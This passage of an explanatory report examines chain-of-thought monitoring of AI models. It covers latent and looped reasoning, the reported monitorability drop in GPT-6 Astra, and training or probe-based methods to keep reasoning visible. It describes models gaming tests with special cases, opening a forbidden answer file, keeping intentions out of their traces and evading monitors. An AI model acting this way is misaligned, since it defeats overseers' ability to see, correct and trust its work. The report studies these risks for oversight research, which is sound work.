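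In the other case study, researchers added a false statement that an expert endorsed a particular answer. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 selected cases by whether the statement had changed the model's answer. The researchers then copied activations from runs without the statement into runs with it, but seven tests failed to find a compact part of the network responsible for the change. The monitor could therefore succeed without anyone understanding the mechanism. A rule that used only the final answer sorted the cases equally well, so the monitor's success also revealed little about the value of the trace.

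Neither study establishes that a trace was fully faithful or unfaithful, and both used small samples. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which links they tested: from the computation to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict.

### How an incomplete trace can still help

A model's written reasoning can help a monitor detect misbehaviour even when it is incomplete. Suppose a misbehaving model writes a revealing sentence in 60% of runs and a well-behaved model writes something similar in 1%. If one model in a hundred misbehaves, finding such a sentence raises the probability of misbehaviour from 1% to about 38%. Not finding one lowers it only to 0.4%, so the absence of a revealing sentence is weak evidence of safety.

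Monitoring many runs can also make up for omissions. If each run has a 20% chance of exposing a bad habit, 20 independent runs have about a 99% chance of exposing it at least once. This calculation fails if training has taught the model to conceal the habit every time.

A monitor can sometimes detect an influence that the written reasoning doesn't mention. In one example from the course project, a DeepSeek model calculated that a man should have $35 left, noticed that the problem gave a different amount and blamed an error in the problem. It then gave the wrong answer that the prompt had suggested, without mentioning the suggestion. A monitor could still see that the answer didn't follow from the calculation. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports that monitors reading the written reasoning can do as well as a probe on the activations when reliance on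 a hint produces such a mismatch, as in mathematics. Detection is harder when the influence doesn't affect the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which monitorability was lower when a planted answer affected mainly the final response than when another condition also shaped the intermediate steps.

Follow-up questions can also give a monitor more text to read. In preliminary tests, OpenAI had models answer questions such as whether they had used a hint, while their original reasoning remained in context. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when the original reasoning was short. Monitoring worked better with access to the reasoning behind the follow-up answers than with the answers alone, so that reasoning still contained information missing from the answers.

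## What changes when search moves back inside the network?

An ordinary language model can send a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing a token. Developers can remove this limit by feeding the last layer's activations back in as the next input, or by running the same layers several times before each token. Both are forms of latent reasoning, in which a model carries out several steps in its activations without writing them down. Latent reasoning uses fewer tokens, but it removes text that a monitor could have read.

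### Vectors in place of words

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes Coconut, a method published by Hao and colleagues in 2025 that feeds a model's activations back into it as input. The model reads the question and then a marker that starts the latent phase. During this phase, the software uses the vector from the last layer directly as the next input instead of sampling a token. After a fixed number of these vectors, a second marker ends the phase and the model writes its answer. In training, the model first learns to write out its reasoning steps, and the developers then replace them with vectors one step at a time.

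GPT-2 Small, the model in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, has 12 layers. With six latent vectors, it can run up to 84 layers in sequence before it answers. Each vector can also carry more information than a token, since it consists of 768 numbers, while a token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most 16 bits. In Countdown, a model that reasons in text has to write either 55 + 36 = 91 or 55 + 19 = 74 first, but a single vector could in principle represent both.

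Hao and colleagues concluded that Coconut does something similar on logic puzzles, exploring several branches in parallel as a breadth-first search would. Their ProsQA puzzles require the model to follow chains of facts about which categories belong to which others, then choose between two categories. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated the training, Coconut solved 98.0% of these puzzles, compared with 74.2% for a model that wrote out its reasoning and 76.0% for one that answered immediately.

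To see whether the vectors explained this advantage, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent phase early. On ProsQA and a similar set of puzzles, Coconut rarely needed any latent vectors to give the same answers it gave with all six. The same was true of CODI, a related method that trains one model to reason both in writing and in vectors, and makes its activations just before the answer similar in both cases. Coconut's advantage on ProsQA therefore seems to come from its training rather than from a search in the latent vectors. On grade-school mathematics, however, the models usually needed half to two-thirds of their vectors. Coconut got 33.1% of these problems right, CODI 42.2% and the model with written reasoning 41.6%.

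### A model that runs its layers in a loop

Running the same layers repeatedly is called recurrent depth. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers first turn the text *x* into activations *h*<sub>0</sub> = *P*(*x*). A block of four layers, *R*, then processes its own output again and again:

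*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *R*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>), for *i* = 1, …, *K*.

Two final layers, *C*, turn the result into a probability for every possible next token. With *K* = 30, the model runs 124 layers for each token, although it stores the weights of only eight.

Huginn's developers varied the number of loops at random during training, so the final layers learned to work with the activations from any loop. Cui and Ye could therefore apply them after each one:

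*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = softmax(*C*(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>)).

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is what the model would have predicted if it had stopped at loop *i*. A probe only estimates what the activations contain, but this method gives the model's actual output after each loop.

Cui and Ye wrote 260 four-option questions on facts, definitions, logic and arithmetic, some of them deliberately misleading. They ran Huginn for 30 loops on each question, with the answers in 25 different orders. One question was how starfish are classified, given that they aren't fish. Huginn's probability was spread across the options at first, then highest for "fish", and finally highest for the right answer, "echinoderm".

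A run counted as backtracking if one answer led for at least three loops in a row and a different answer later led for at least three and was still ahead at the end. This happened in 32% of runs. In 72% of those runs, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as "fish" is in the starfish example.

Each question also came in an easy version, with obviously unrelated wrong answers. Cui and Ye treated the exploration phase as over once the probabilities had barely changed for three loops. According to the abstract, the easy answers shortened this phase by 54%, but according to the body of the paper, the ordinary questions took 54% more loops than the easy ones. These are different results, since if the easy version takes 10 loops and the ordinary one 15.4, the easy version is only 35% shorter. In a third version with no right answer, the probabilities stayed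 spread out through all 30 loops.

### Do the reversals correct errors?

Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in runs with a reversal than in runs without one, and conclude that revising makes the model more accurate. But this is a correlation between different runs, often on different questions. When a misleading question leads Huginn to favour the wrong answer throughout, it lowers the accuracy of the runs without a reversal, so reversals could look useful even if they did nothing.

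Only 52% of the reversals ended at the right answer. If that is also the accuracy of the runs with a reversal, the others were right about 39% of the time. (This reads the 34% as a relative difference. If it meant percentage points, the other runs would have been right only 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing.)

A better test would compare the model's answer before and after each reversal in the same run. The paper's breakdown of abandoned answers doesn't allow this, because it covers only the three wrong options, whose shares add up to 100%. Either Huginn never abandoned a right answer or the breakdown leaves those cases out. With three options, the share expected by chance is about a third, not the 25% that the paper gives. The observed 72% is still far above a third.

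Huginn shows two signs of implicit search that researchers have tested for in chess and Sokoban networks. Its activations represent several candidates, and the leading candidate can change. Cui and Ye did not alter the activations to find out why it changes. The model might reject "fish" after evaluating it, or a quick association might favour "fish" before a slower calculation favours "echinoderm". The even spread across candidates at the beginning could be exploration, or the model might not have worked anything out yet. The prompt also supplied all four candidates, so the experiment doesn't test whether Huginn can generate its own. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite earlier work on Huginn that found evidence against both structured step-by-step reasoning and gradual refinement of an answer.

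### Can people read latent reasoning?

Cui and Ye argue that looped models are unusually transparent because researchers can follow the probabilities from loop to loop. This works well when the answer is one of four options. In a long programming task, the same method would show the model's changing prediction for the next token, such as a bracket or the word "if", but not its reasons for choosing one plan over another.

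Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for whole solutions in the latent vectors of Coconut and CODI. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the task is to find how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The researchers converted each vector into the ten tokens it most resembled. They then worked backward from 70, looking for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and then for the numbers that produce those.

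When the model's answer was right, researchers found a complete known solution in 93% of cases for Coconut and 71% for CODI, counting numbers that appeared in the question. As a control, they looked for solutions to other problems, trying five each time. They found one of these in only 7% of cases for Coconut and 2% for CODI, so the method does not find solutions everywhere.

The method was much less successful when the model was wrong, finding a known solution in 36% of cases for Coconut and 24% for CODI. It also did worse on longer problems. For Coconut, the share fell from 99% with two steps to 38% with five, though only 13 problems had five steps. A more serious problem for oversight is that the method can only find solutions the researchers already know to look for, while a monitor is most useful when a model does something nobody expected.

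*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, from August 2026, compared monitors for written and latent reasoning. The researchers used versions of a one-billion-weight Llama model. Some wrote out their reasoning, some answered at once, and others used CODI or SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI that also trains each latent vector to match one written step. Some prompts included a hint with the right answer, and the monitors had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Because some of the models rarely followed hints, the researchers first trained them to do so.

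The most reliable monitor overall was a probe on the activations at the model's final answer. The table shows how often this probe scored a case where the hint changed the answer higher than one where it didn't. Chance is 0.5. The first number in each cell is for questions like those used in training, calculated from the changes the researchers report. The second is for a different set of questions.

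| How the model reasons | Mathematics | Everyday questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In writing | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| In vectors (CODI) | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| In vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |
| Not at all | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |

The researchers conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. Their figures support this for mathematics. But on everyday questions, the probes for the two latent models lost much more accuracy when the questions changed, and the SIM-CoT probe fell almost to chance.

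Converting the latent vectors back into text had similarly mixed results. For mathematics, a trained monitor reading the converted text did about as well as one reading written reasoning. For everyday questions, the converted text was mostly unreadable, and SIM-CoT's own decoder produced the same uninformative sentence pattern every time.

Detecting a hint is also easier than following a hidden plan. A hint's influence is still present when the model writes its answer, and the probe relied mostly on activations from that point. Those activations might contain no summary of a plan with twenty hidden steps. The study included no looped models, so its results can't be applied directly to GPT-6 Astra.

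### GPT-6 Astra

Latent reasoning became a public controversy in September 2026, when OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, although some of the evidence for this comes from monitors that read its traces.

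Around the same time, a press report said that Astra uses recurrent depth. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention the technique. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), a commentary on the system card, OpenAI accepts that Astra uses recurrent depth but denies that this caused the drop in monitorability. The commentary describes the amount of recurrence as small, which is consistent with the statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By comparison, Huginn at 30 loops runs more than 15 times as many layers as it stores.

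Pachocki was nevertheless pessimistic about monitoring. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, published by OpenAI, he wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", as quoted in the commentary. He also wrote that the company would hold back further scaling if necessary, but that broader interventions were required as well. The podcaster Rob Wiblin went much further, accusing OpenAI of destroying the only meaningful safety assurance available in order to stay competitive.

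Tomek Korbak, the first author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and an OpenAI researcher at the time, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct training on the traces or changes in architecture. He also pointed out that the monitors OpenAI uses every day check the model's actions as well as its traces, and that they still worked reliably.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers around the start of October, and that the three had been raising concerns about keeping models legible. OpenAI accused them of a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to their raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account.

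### Three possible causes

At least three changes could make a model's traces less informative. The programming agent from earlier, which adds a special case to pass a test, might use its activations, rather than the text, to compare the special case with a proper repair. It might write a shorter trace that records the decision but not the rejected options. Or it might become able to leave the comparison out when it has a reason to. A monitor would see much the same text in each case, but developers would need different remedies.

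The first change is more computation per token. Recurrent depth provides this directly, as does a larger network, and a network can also learn to use its existing layers better. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. According to the commentary, Astra could solve problems that take people roughly 30 minutes, whereas the commentary's author would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general ability. The institute warned that the estimate may be too high because Astra might have seen the test problems in training. If the estimate is right, Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier OpenAI models could, but the estimate doesn't show whether recurrent depth, size or training made the difference.

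Shorter traces also matter, since they give a monitor less to read. OpenAI found in 2025 that models are easier to monitor when they reason for longer, and Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Astra's monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths", according to the system card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

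CoT controllability is the extent to which a model can change its trace when told to, for example by avoiding a certain word or writing only in lower case. It rose sharply in Astra. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the share of such instructions that each model followed in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Instructions followed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
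| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The tests measure how well a model follows harmless style instructions, such as keeping a word out of its reasoning trace. A model that can do this might also be able to keep an intention out of the trace, but it could do well on the tests without ever concealing anything unless told to.

According to the commentary, monitorability stayed high on some tests and fell mainly in areas such as destructive actions and health questions, where a model might have reason to leave its reasoning out. This pattern suggests that models control what they write in the trace. But the commentary also notes that the tests differ in how much they require written reasoning at all, so more computation per token could produce a similar pattern.

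The causes also overlap. A model that computes more per token needs fewer tokens, and a model that doesn't need its trace for the task can vary what it writes there more freely. Developers could separate these causes by running a looped model such as Huginn with different numbers of loops while keeping the traces the same length. If monitorability fell as the loops increased, computation per token would be responsible. If it stayed the same, they would have to look for the cause in training.

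### Does reinforcement learning raise or lower controllability?

Astra's controllability was surprising because OpenAI had published reassuring results six months earlier, in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. No frontier model of the time followed more than 15.4% of the instructions about its trace. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had already used the word and then used it four more times.

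OpenAI also reported that reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their traces. The controllability score of one version of OLMo-3-7B fell by more than a factor of ten during training. According to the commentary, Astra's control over its trace instead increased during training.

The two results conflict only if reinforcement learning always has the same effect. The March result on training comes from one open model with seven billion weights, trained on mathematics with RLVR directly from a base model. Rewards for right answers in mathematics don't depend on whether the model follows instructions about the style of its trace, so it could easily lose whatever ability it had to follow them. Developers train commercial models on many more kinds of task, including following detailed instructions, and that skill might carry over to the trace even if no reward depends on the trace.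 This explanation is plausible, but the published experiments don't test it.

The models also differ in more than their reinforcement learning. In March, OpenAI found that larger open models had somewhat more control over their traces than smaller ones, and Astra is probably far larger than OLMo-3-7B. Pretraining data may have changed too. The commentary points out that recent training text may contain many descriptions of AI companies reading chains of thought. A model could learn from these that someone is likely to read its own. Text written by earlier models can also pass on their habits. Olmo, for example, learned from other models' traces to begin its reasoning with "Okay". Trace length is less likely to explain the rise. Control is easier in short traces, but the figures for Astra, Sol and GPT-5.5 compare traces of similar length.

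In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how its models changed from GPT-5 to Astra. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the study linked the decline in transparency to growing capability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save compute. Korbak's explanation in September gave architecture a smaller role. They could both be right, since the study covers several generations of models and Korbak was explaining the drop in Astra. The magazine also reports that models with more control over their traces were not always better at evading monitors, so the researchers treat controllability as an indirect sign of risk.

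The March finding was therefore accurate for the models tested but did not establish a general rule. More reinforcement learning will not by itself keep traces hard to control, so developers have to measure controllability again for each new model and training method.

### Training models to keep their traces informative

If monitorability depends on training, developers may be able to train for it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from mutual information, which measures how much the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output:

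*I*(trace; output) = *H*(output) − *H*(output | trace).

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits, and the second term is the uncertainty that remains after reading the trace. Suppose a model cheats in half of its runs. Before reading the trace, a monitor has one bit of uncertainty about whether a given run is honest. Reading it removes the whole bit if the trace always reveals whether the model cheated, and none of it if every trace contains the same stock phrases.

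Anwar and colleagues show that mutual information above zero is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. A trace could contain the information in a form that the monitor can't interpret, which they call the information gap. Latent reasoning can reduce the information in the trace itself, and a better monitor can't recover information that the trace lacks.

*Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It* (2025) reports that suitable training objectives can systematically improve monitorability. Such an objective must not teach a model to leave evidence out of its trace, as a penalty for suspicious traces can. One option is to reward the model whenever the monitor's verdict is right, even if the model cheated.

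In the earlier example, honest work passes the tests 30% of the time and cheating passes 90% of the time. Suppose the model earns one point for passing and another if the monitor correctly judges whether it cheated. If the monitor judges honest work and open cheating correctly but misses silent cheating, the model earns on average 1.3 points for honest work, 1.9 for cheating openly and 0.9 for cheating silently. It then has no reason to hide its cheating. But open cheating still earns 0.6 points more than honest work, as it would without the monitor, so developers would still have to repair the tests. They would also need an independent way to find out whether the model had cheated, at least during training.

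*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a model's outputs to look safe can make its traces less revealing, even when the monitor sees only the outputs. One reason is that the output depends on the text before it. A safe-looking trace can make a safe output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces safe-looking traces. Two countermeasures proposed in the paper improved the balance between monitorability and performance.

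Developers could also limit the hidden computation. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues propose training a model to end its forward passes early when the next token is easy to predict. This is roughly the reverse of recurrent depth. With less computation available between tokens, the model should have to write down more of its reasoning, which would make its answers longer. A company that adopted the method alone would have to accept longer answers while its competitors moved toward more hidden computation.

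### Reading activations instead

When reasoning no longer appears in the text, developers can monitor activations instead. OpenAI lists this among the methods it is investigating for Astra. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible problems before an answer reaches the user.

The interpretability company Goodfire has used probes during training. In one experiment, models were given mathematics puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. Ordinary training rewarded success, and the models learned to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe that detects cheating to penalise this, and reports that its technique sharply reduces the tendency to cheat. The models were only about one three-hundredth the size of frontier systems.

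A model trained against a probe might learn to evade it instead of learning to stop cheating, as with training against a monitor that reads traces. The researchers who compared monitors for written and latent reasoning leave open which probes would still work after such training. They suggest designing latent models for oversight from the start, for example by reserving some latent vectors and training them to carry the information a monitor needs.

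A probe also covers much less than a written trace, because it tests for one property chosen in advance, while a person reading a trace can notice problems nobody was looking for. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes using several layers of protection, including sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach, so that safety doesn't depend on monitoring alone.
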